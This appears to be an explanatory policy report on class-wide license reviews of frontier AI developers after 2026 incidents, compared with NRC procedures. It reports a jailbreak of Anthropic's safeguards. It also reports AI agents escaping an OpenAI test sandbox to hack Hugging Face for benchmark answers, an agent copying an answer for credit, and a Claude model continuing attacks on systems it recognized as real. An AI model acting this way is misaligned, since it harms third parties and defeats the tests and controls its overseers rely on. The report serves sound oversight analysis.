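# Industry-wide license review after an incident at one frontier AI developer

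## What is an industry-wide license review?

In an industry-wide license review, a regulator responds to an incident at one company by examining every licensed company that may share the fault, whether or not each has had an incident. Suppose that a language model from developer A helps an intruder break into a hospital's computers. Developers B and C have had no trouble so far, but they train their models in much the same way as A and protect them against misuse with much the same tools. A regulator that licenses all three could leave B and C alone, on the theory that A was careless, or shut down all three until somebody understands the failure. An industry-wide review is a middle course in which the regulator examines B and C as well as A.

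An industry-wide license review is more accurately called a class-wide review, since the companies under review need not make up the whole industry. Suppose an incident occurs at company A, the incident developer. Companies B and C are peer developers, meaning that their systems may have the same fault. If the fault is in a filter that A and B bought from one vendor, while C wrote its own, C does not belong in the class. A vendor, tool or dataset on which several developers rely is called a common supplier. The regulator is looking for a shared vulnerability, which is a weakness present in the systems of more than one developer for a common reason. The common reason is the hard part to establish, because two companies can have the same weakness by coincidence. If employees at A and B each happen to leave a password in public, both companies have the same problem, but finding it at A is hardly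 evidence about B.

Regulators of older technologies have procedures for this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can ask the owners of many reactors the same questions after an event at one plant, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order work on every aircraft of an affected design.

### Licenses, license actions and incidents

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general US statute on how federal agencies make decisions, defines a license broadly to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission". An AI developer's license would permit it to develop a model, deploy it (make it available to users), or both. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a scheme in which a government must clear a product before anyone can develop, produce and market it. The paper offers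 the FAA, the NRC and the Food and Drug Administration as models for applying such a scheme to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

A license can cover a company (the licensee), a particular model, or each separately. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed separate approvals for each, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company would need a federal charter to operate, and its high-risk systems would need further approval before release. After an incident, a regulator with both kinds of license could withdraw approval for one model without revoking the company's right to operate.

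A license action is a regulator's decision to modify, suspend or revoke a license. For example, a regulator might modify a license by letting a developer keep its model on the market only if it checks the identity of every customer who wants help with computer security.

The Administrative Procedure Act has a rule on timing that bears harder on B and C than on A. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the licensee written notice of "the facts or conduct which may warrant the action" and a chance to comply. The rule has exceptions for willful violations and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. With A, the regulator has an incident to put in the notice. With B it has, at first, only an inference from what happened at A. Unless the danger is pressing enough for the safety exception, the regulator needs facts about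 B's own systems, and the simplest way to get them is to ask. (The rule covers withdrawal, suspension, revocation and annulment. Modification is not on the list, so a new condition on B's license may be easier to impose than a suspension.)

"Incident" is the slipperiest of these words. At its core is an event in which a model causes serious harm, or in which the developer loses control of the model. Beyond that core the bills in Congress disagree, and the disagreement decides whether a review ever starts. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

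- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

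If a researcher finds a way past a model's protections and reports it, and no harm is done, the case probably falls outside all four. Under the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another House bill, a near miss would count if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. In the July 2026 breach that preceded the bill, an agent built on OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If a definition excluded such an event, the event would not be grounds for asking other developers how they isolate their own tests.

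### How developers train and protect a model

Whether B shares A's fault depends on how each company built its model, so a few terms from the workshop are necessary.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage. The developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and other data, and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Different developers use much of the same public internet data, which is one reason to suspect that their models share weaknesses.

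*Reinforcement learning* comes later. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model learns whatever earns a high score, which can differ from what the developer wanted. Reinforcement learning is one of several "post-training" techniques, which developers apply after the initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. Two models with nearly identical pretraining can behave quite differently, so for a regulator, similar pretraining is weak evidence of a shared fault if the fault arose at a later stage.

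*Architecture* is how a model's weights fit together and how information moves through them. Nearly all large language models use some version of the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. A class defined as "everyone who uses a transformer" would include almost the entire industry, so it would give the regulator almost no information. Finer details of architecture may distinguish developers better, but companies often keep those secret.

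*Safeguards* limit what a model does or what people can use it for. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are built around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or an isolated environment meant to keep a model under test off the open internet. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and it is universal if it works across most forbidden requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Companies that respond to the same worry at about the same time may well choose similar protections. If one of these protections fails at A, it is reasonable to ask B about its own version, even before anyone knows whether the two have a common origin.

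Developers make *derived models* from other models, either by modifying the original model's weights or by training a new model on its answers. The second method requires only the ability to ask the original model questions. With either method, the derived model may inherit a flaw from the original. Its developer may not know about the flaw, and the original developer may not know that the derived model exists.

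### Three scopes and four strengths

After an incident, the regulator chooses the scope and the strength of its response, two choices that people often confuse. The response can cover a single model, everything one developer makes, or a class of developers. It can also take one of four strengths. A notice describes the problem and leaves the recipient to act on it. An information demand requires the recipient to answer questions, often under oath, while its license stays in force. An order for tests or fixes requires the recipient to do specified work. A suspension temporarily stops development or deployment. Any scope can be combined with any strength, which gives twelve possible responses to the hospital break-in.

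| | One model | One developer | A class of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | The regulator describes the weakness to A and names the affected model | The regulator warns A that its other models may have the weakness | A, B and C all receive the same description |
| **Information demand** | A explains how this model's safeguards failed | A answers for its training and testing methods across all models | A, B and C answer the same questions by the same date |
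| **Required tests or fixes** | A repairs the model and shows that the repair works | A tests all its models and repairs those that fail | Every developer with the suspect feature runs the test and repairs what fails |
| **Suspension** | A withdraws the model | A stops developing or deploying all its models | A, B and C all stop |

Only the actions in the bottom row take a model off the market. A class-wide review can stay in the upper rows throughout, with every license in force, and end with the finding that B is fine. A regulator can also use more than one box. It could suspend A's model on Monday, send questions to B and C on Tuesday, and wait for the answers before deciding on anything further. If C can prove it never used the faulty component, it leaves the class. If B's answers show the same weakness, B moves down a row.

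Mistakes do much more harm toward the bottom right corner. A mistaken notice to three companies wastes some engineers' time, though a careless one could also reveal a live weakness to attackers. If a regulator mistakenly suspends all three companies, customers lose the suspect model and its substitutes. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), advises business customers to secure a contractual right to switch to a competitor's model if the government takes their usual one offline. That is sensible advice when the regulator suspends only A, but it doesn't help a hospital whose main and fallback suppliers are suspended at the same time.

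Too narrow a scope also has drawbacks, and a case from the summer of 2026 may be an example. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to share two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Spencer Fane, the department acted because Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's own tests indicated that less capable models could produce the same results. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, and Spencer Fane does not list the models it tested. But if some of them belonged to other companies, the government applied the strongest measure in the grid to one developer for a weakness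 that several shared. The restrictions ended almost 20 days later, after Anthropic made a set of commitments to the government that no other developer had to make.

### A license that does not yet exist

As of December 2026, the United States has no statutory license for frontier developers. A company can train and release a frontier model without a federal agency's permission. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An essay in Just Security, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), argues that the president could not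 have created such a requirement unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

Some observers think a license already exists in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) compares the action against Anthropic with what OpenAI did two weeks later. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and in July the administration reportedly approved a broad release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly calls the result an involuntary licensing regime. They have a point about who holds the power, but a de facto license lacks most of what would be useful for a class-wide review. As of mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell which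 models it covered. Without a public standard or a public list of licensees, it is hard to say who belongs in a class or what B would have to show in order to leave it. And the license that Commerce demanded in June was an export license, which governs sharing a model with foreign nationals, not building one or offering it to Americans.

State law does not fill the gap. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that the incident definitions in these statutes give no authority to interrupt a model during or after an incident. Congress had not yet enacted mandatory requirements as of late November, as Tam reports in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,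 2026) relayed a report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, was reworking the bill.

Even if that bill passed as introduced, it would license the outside organizations that assess the largest developers, not the developers themselves. Large developers would have to register, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's model for a limited period after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A lawyer might argue that registration makes these companies licensees, since the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a license includes "registration". The argument looks weak to the extent that developers would only have to file with the government, not obtain its permission. Jayapal's charter is much closer to a true license, but so far it is a framework,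 not an introduced bill.

The nuclear and aviation procedures already exist in writing and have track records, but the AI license to which a regulator would attach them is hypothetical, so the subject is partly a question of design. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that contracts with developers can start oversight but will bind only willing developers, and that durable oversight will need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. It also warns against relying too heavily on the methods of older industries, which were developed for slower technologies, within one country's borders, and for risks that people could mostly describe in advance. It adds that an AI system may be able to read the check and plan around it. This particularly affects the third row of the grid, because a regulator who orders a test on B's model cannot assume, as an inspector testing every valve of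 a certain type can, that being watched will not improve the behavior of what is tested.

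## Did the AI incidents of 2026 stay with one developer?

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the US government reason to ask whether a fault at one AI developer existed at others. In June, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models over a jailbreak. It imposed none on rivals' models, though it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed or confirmed that their own models had entered real organizations' systems during tests.

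### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners doing defensive security work could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public and relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block it when it seems to involve dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic called Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Anyone who got past Fable 5's classifiers could therefore, in principle, use capabilities that no competitor offered.

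Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the matter with US officials, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times published as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Jassy's warning set off the government's action, but he reportedly raised broad concerns about frontier models and did not single out Anthropic's.

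Anthropic switched both models off because of a letter it received from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export license it would not otherwise need. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not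 explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg News report carried by News Times (2026).

Officials gave more reasons outside the letter. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, and that Anthropic had rejected a request to pause the release. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). A senior official blamed a loss of trust (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call included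 only a request to take Fable 5 down, with no details.

The closest thing to an official finding came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that oversees export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce group that tests frontier models. He added that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

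These reasons have different consequences for Anthropic's competitors. If the problem was that someone could get past the safeguards, any developer with similar safeguards may have the same problem. If it was the capability behind the safeguards, only developers with an equally capable model may have it. If it was how Anthropic behaved on the telephone, it concerns only Anthropic. An administration official gave Axios the second reason, Nolan reports. The official said that other models on the market did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. That is a coherent reason for sparing OpenAI and Google, but it depends on a measurement, and the official did not say who had made it or how.

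Politics could also explain the choice. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two were in litigation. Sacks denied any connection, but The Irish Times reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the June action as proof that his department had been right to drop the company.

### Was the weakness common?

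Anthropic argued in its defense that other companies' models could do the same thing. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published on the night of June 12, said that the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. On June 30 the company added that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older Claude Opus 4.8 had all identified the same flaws as Fable 5. It said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every model Anthropic tested could do that as well. It named eight of those models, three of them from other companies.

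This is one party's evidence, since Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In the government's account, as reported by Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The two accounts cannot both be right, and if the officials were right, it hardly matters what GPT-5.5 can do with a few minor flaws.

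According to Anthropic, other models also found the flaws without anyone having to bypass a safeguard. So GPT-5.5 either had no safeguard at that point or had one that allowed the request. This comparison shows that the models shared an ability, but it doesn't establish that they shared a vulnerability. Testing for that would require trying the same technique on every model, using requests that each developer means to block. Anthropic did not report such a test.

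Anthropic made the more general claim that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a few specific behaviors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said much the same to the Financial Times. Most people in the field agree that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks, she said, and the government should expect that OpenAI's and Google's models "are capable of similar things". Toner has no product to defend, so her view deserves more weight than Anthropic's. But it is an expectation based on the general state of the technology, and does not establish that Amazon's technique would have worked on a particular rival's model.

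Anthropic also argued that the government would essentially halt all new deployments of frontier models if it applied the same standard to every developer. That may well be true, and it is a good argument against suspending a model over one narrow jailbreak, but it gives the government little reason not to ask other developers about jailbreaks of their models.

On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer, whether other models already in public use had it, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether any other developer had received or would receive such a letter from the department. According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that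 the government independently assesses frontier models, but he gave no results. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the hearing that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30 he withdrew the controls, citing the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. It was not immediately clear what had reduced those risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A new classifier Anthropic had trained was the one change outsiders could see. By the company's count, it blocked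 Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more harmless coding requests.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8. This is odd, because in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. A user can presumably still get that information in the same conversation, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it. Either the repair did little for public safety, or Anthropic's tests are wrong and the government had a better case in June than Anthropic admitted.

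Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find the technique. On the first criterion, a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do the same. Amazon's finding would therefore score low if Anthropic's tests are sound, a result that would favor Anthropic, which proposed the scale. A regulator would still have to test other developers' models to score any jailbreak, and nobody in the government had publicly done this in June.

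### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure their full capability, it ran them without the classifiers that protect its public products. The models worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026), but they could install software packages through a third-party tool that OpenAI hosted internally. They found a previously unknown flaw in the tool and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed the intrusion. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

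According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report of August 26 said that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a customer's account at another company, Modal Labs, and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, on OpenAI's own systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

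OpenAI was responsible for some of what went wrong. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged the agents, and the on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents on the internet, where they were not supposed to be. A competitor with more cautious staff might have stopped the test in May.

Another part of the explanation could apply to other companies. OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged the behavior. When the tools that agents were supposed to use broke down, the agents learned to probe their environment for workarounds, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program got hold of the original, copied the answer and received full credit. Other developers also use reinforcement learning, which is a reason to ask whether their agents learned the same habit but doesn't prove that they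 did.

OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It tightened the configuration of its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research, and reported the flaw to the maker of the tool. It also invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. At the end of August it was still holding back some model work, including the release of its next flagship, Astra. In the first legal demands that Axios reports, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

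### Three more developers and one testing firm

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records to see whether Claude, too, had ever reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found suspicious transcripts that same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

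The search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, reached real organizations' systems. At that rate, an auditor who read a thousand transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding one. Searching every run was possible because Anthropic generally stores the records of its benchmark tests. A company that discards its records could not have done the same.

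All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The earliest incidents happened in April. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got access to a database with several hundred rows of an organization's live data. In another, software that Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the third, an internal research model compromised a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

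Anthropic stressed the difference between this and what had happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, while Claude had used a connection that was already open and believed that everything it reached was part of the exercise. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) draws the same distinction. The distinction is fair, and it matters for the remedy because a company can close an open connection quickly, but the open connection doesn't fully explain what happened. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short and that the company will do more training on the point.

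Anthropic also promised closer monitoring of its tests, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on its vendors. It urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

Meta's disclosure was less voluntary. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (The Information) that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on August 5 and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters (2026). Irregular linked the breach to the same evaluation fault, Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Meta said it was still investigating and would publish more once it had the facts, so it had no repair to announce at that stage.

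Google was the last developer to confirm an incident. According to a press report that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this in September, about two months after Anthropic had publicly named Irregular. Willison's entry does not explain the delay or mention any changes at Google.

| Developer | Who ran the test | Real systems entered | How the case became public |
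|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | OpenAI | Hugging Face, plus a few accounts on other services | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI identified its models on July 21 |
| **Anthropic** | Anthropic with Irregular | Three organizations, beginning in April | Anthropic searched its records and published on July 30 |
| **Meta** | Irregular | One company | The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it on August 5 |
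| **Google** | Irregular | Three companies, in May | Google confirmed it in September |

Irregular therefore supplies three developers, whose models entered as many as seven organizations in total. The report about Google also lists OpenAI among the companies with similar incidents involving Irregular. It may be referring to a different OpenAI test from the Hugging Face one, which OpenAI describes as an internal test in its own environment, without mentioning Irregular. On the available evidence, the break-in that prompted the search had a different cause from the break-ins it found.

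Anthropic and Meta also describe the cause differently. Meta says that Irregular made an error. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding on both sides and says it is approaching the repairs as if it were responsible. If Irregular configured a machine wrongly, it can correct the machine for all its customers at once. But if each customer assumed that Irregular was blocking internet access, and Irregular assumed that the customer was, the same misunderstanding could occur between any developer and any testing firm.

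### Whom a regulator would have asked

The government could easily have questioned Anthropic's rivals in June. Anthropic was already claiming on the night of the directive that GPT-5.5 could match what Fable 5 had done. Commerce could have sent OpenAI and Google the Amazon report that weekend, asked them to try the technique, and had answers before it decided how long to keep Fable 5 off the market. The case against Anthropic would have been stronger if the rivals' safeguards held, and suspending only one company's models would have made little sense if they failed. The government could have done this even if it thought the threat was urgent. Nolan cites a report that it suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak. The evidence for this is unclear, but a regulator with that fear could suspend one model immediately and question the other developers on the same day.

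After the Hugging Face incident, it was hard to know what to ask. Anthropic found its own incidents because it asked whether any model had reached the internet, by any route, from a test that should have been sealed. It finished looking almost five weeks before OpenAI's full explanation appeared on August 26. A regulator that asked only about the cause of OpenAI's incident would have looked for other users of the flawed software tool, who did need a warning. But as far as anyone has shown, neither Anthropic's incidents nor Meta's involved that tool, so both companies could have answered truthfully that they were unaffected.

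A regulator could have identified Meta and Google most quickly by ordering Irregular to disclose its customer list. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27, and Irregular presumably knew which other developers had used its environments, so the order would have given the regulator both names that week. Instead, the public learned about Meta from a leak and about Google in September.

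A legal duty to report incidents would not have been enough, because a company cannot report what it hasn't noticed. Claude entered three organizations. Anthropic had reached two of them by July 30, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic had the evidence in its own files for up to three months but did not recognize it until another company's accident prompted it to look.

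## How does the US nuclear regulator question every reactor after one plant's event?

Anthropic searched its test records in July because OpenAI had had an accident. No government agency is known to have told it to look. In the nuclear industry, the regulator can prompt such a search. When something goes wrong at one US reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can write to the owners of every other reactor that might have the same problem. It has a graded set of documents for this, ranging from one that only describes what happened to one that can shut a plant down.

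### From a notice to an order

The NRC calls four of these documents generic communications, which it sends to one or more classes of licensees. The 50.54(f) letter, named after the regulation that authorizes it, and the order are above them. The table follows the NRC's (2009) staff directive for the generic communications, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, for the letter and the order.

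| | What the NRC can ask for | Must the licensee answer? | Review beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information notice** | Nothing, though licensees should check whether the problem applies to them | No | A branch chief approves it |
| **Regulatory issue summary** | Voluntary information or participation | No | Usually an informal check for hidden new requirements, and sometimes public comment |
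| **Generic letter** | Information, analysis or action | Yes, in writing | Senior managers, a review committee and the public |
| **Bulletin** | The same, but urgently and for the short term | Yes, in writing and under oath | Senior managers, with committee review before or after |
| **50.54(f) letter** | Information | Yes, under oath | A written justification of the burden, unless the NRC is checking compliance |
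| **Order** | Binding changes, up to a shutdown | Yes, under oath, and the licensee must comply | A cost and safety analysis for most changes to a plant, with exceptions |

The NRC can issue an information notice quickly because the notice cannot request anything or even imply a requirement. Dave Lochbaum, who wrote about reactor safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10* (2013) that owners check whether a notice applies to each site and, where it does, work it into training and plant procedures. A regulatory issue summary has less to do with accidents. The NRC uses it mainly to announce a position, such as its approval of a solution the industry has worked out.

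Generic letters and bulletins look so similar that reactor owners used to complain they couldn't tell them apart. The critical difference, according to the NRC's *Generic Communication Products*, is that only generic letters go through public comment. The NRC publishes a draft and gives the public at least 30 days, and preferably 60, to respond, so generic letters are poorly suited to emergencies.

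The NRC cannot use either document to compel repairs. It can ask a licensee to inspect a valve and can require a written reply, but a licensee that replies that it will not do the inspection has met its legal duty to respond. Only an order or a new regulation can impose the inspection. In the grid of possible responses to an incident, generic communications cover the notice and the information demand, and orders cover required fixes and suspension.

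An order involves more procedure. The licensee must admit or deny each allegation in a sworn answer, and anyone else the order may harm can request a hearing, ordinarily within 20 days. The eCFR also allows the NRC to make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was willful. The Administrative Procedure Act has nearly the same exceptions.

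The NRC has had trouble handling secret information within this scheme. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005) found that the agency's security office was sending advisories to licensees outside the program because its managers thought the formal process took too long. The auditors worried that these advisories might escape legal review and that the NRC might be unable to follow up on its requests. By 2009 the directive recognized security advisories as a category. They are the nearest nuclear equivalent to a confidential warning about a new jailbreak. They can warn a whole class of licensees about an urgent vulnerability and recommend voluntary precautions, but they can't require information or action.

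### The duty to answer

The NRC can require answers to a 50.54(f) letter because every operating license for a US power reactor includes a condition that the licensee will submit "written statements, signed under oath or affirmation" whenever the NRC asks. The statements are meant to let the Commission decide "whether or not the license should be modified, suspended, or revoked". eCFR's *Information requests* shows that the NRC has put the same condition into Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial nuclear plants.

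The NRC does not have to allege a violation or show that a plant has the fault before sending the letter, because the letter's purpose is to find out whether the fault is there. NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation* describes staff using the power when they see a potential problem at "a particular plant or series of plants", then using the answers to judge whether the situation is serious enough for an order. After an incident at AI developer A, a similar license condition would let a regulator require developers B and C to answer questions before anyone has evidence against them.

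Unless the NRC is checking that a plant complies with its existing license, it must prepare its reasons before sending the request and show that the issue's potential safety significance justifies the burden. If NRC staff did the evaluation, the agency's top staff official (the Executive Director for Operations) or a designee must approve the justification. A plausible reason to suspect that the plants share a serious defect should be enough, which is a much lower standard than proving that they do.

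A separate law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, applies when a federal agency sends the same questions to ten or more respondents. The agency must justify the questions to the White House budget office and estimate how much work they will cause. The NRC handles this with a standing approval for its reactor regulations. The budget office's rules presume that a request to most of an industry reaches ten respondents, so the law could apply even if an AI regulator questioned only four or five developers. The regulator would be safer getting approval before the first incident.

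### When the NRC can require a change

It is harder for the NRC to require changes at a plant than to ask questions about it. A required change to a licensed plant's equipment, design, procedures or staff organization is called a backfit if it results from a new regulation or from the NRC staff's new interpretation of an old one. Under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC must ordinarily document an analysis showing that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public or of national security, according to eCFR's *Backfitting*. The analysis must also show that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant.

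Suppose a pump fails at one plant and the NRC wants forty others to install a second pump. The NRC's analysis would cover the change in the risk of a radioactive release, the radiation exposure of the workers who install the pump, the cost of the pump, the electricity each plant can't sell while it is shut down, and whether the extra pump makes the plant more complicated to run. The rule also tells the NRC to consider how differences in "facility type, design or age" affect the relevance and practicality of the change. If ten of the forty plants cool the same equipment by other means, the second pump may be justified only at the other thirty.

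The rule excuses the NRC from this analysis in three situations:

- the change is necessary to bring a plant into compliance with its license, existing rules or orders, or its owner's written commitments;
- the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public;
- the NRC is defining, or redefining, how much protection counts as adequate.

In each of these cases the NRC must still write down its reasons, though in an emergency it can act first and write afterward. It cannot reject a change that adequate protection requires because of cost, but it can consider cost when choosing among several ways to make the change. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it left room to weigh costs even where adequate protection was at stake.

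The rule does not define adequate protection, so much depends on the Commission's judgment. An AI regulator would have to rely on its own judgment even more. The NRC can often use the compliance exception because it has built up detailed requirements over decades, and a plant may turn out not to meet them. A new AI agency would have few such requirements, so it would almost always have to argue from adequate protection or from costs and benefits.

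The NRC's internal Committee to Review Generic Requirements checks proposed backfits, including the actions requested in bulletins and generic letters. It conducted only one complex review between June 2025 and May 2026, according to *Annual Report on the Review Activities of the Committee* (King, 2026). In that review, the committee endorsed a proposal to stop the NRC from using "increased standardization" as a reason to change certified reactor designs or to issue orders to individual plants.

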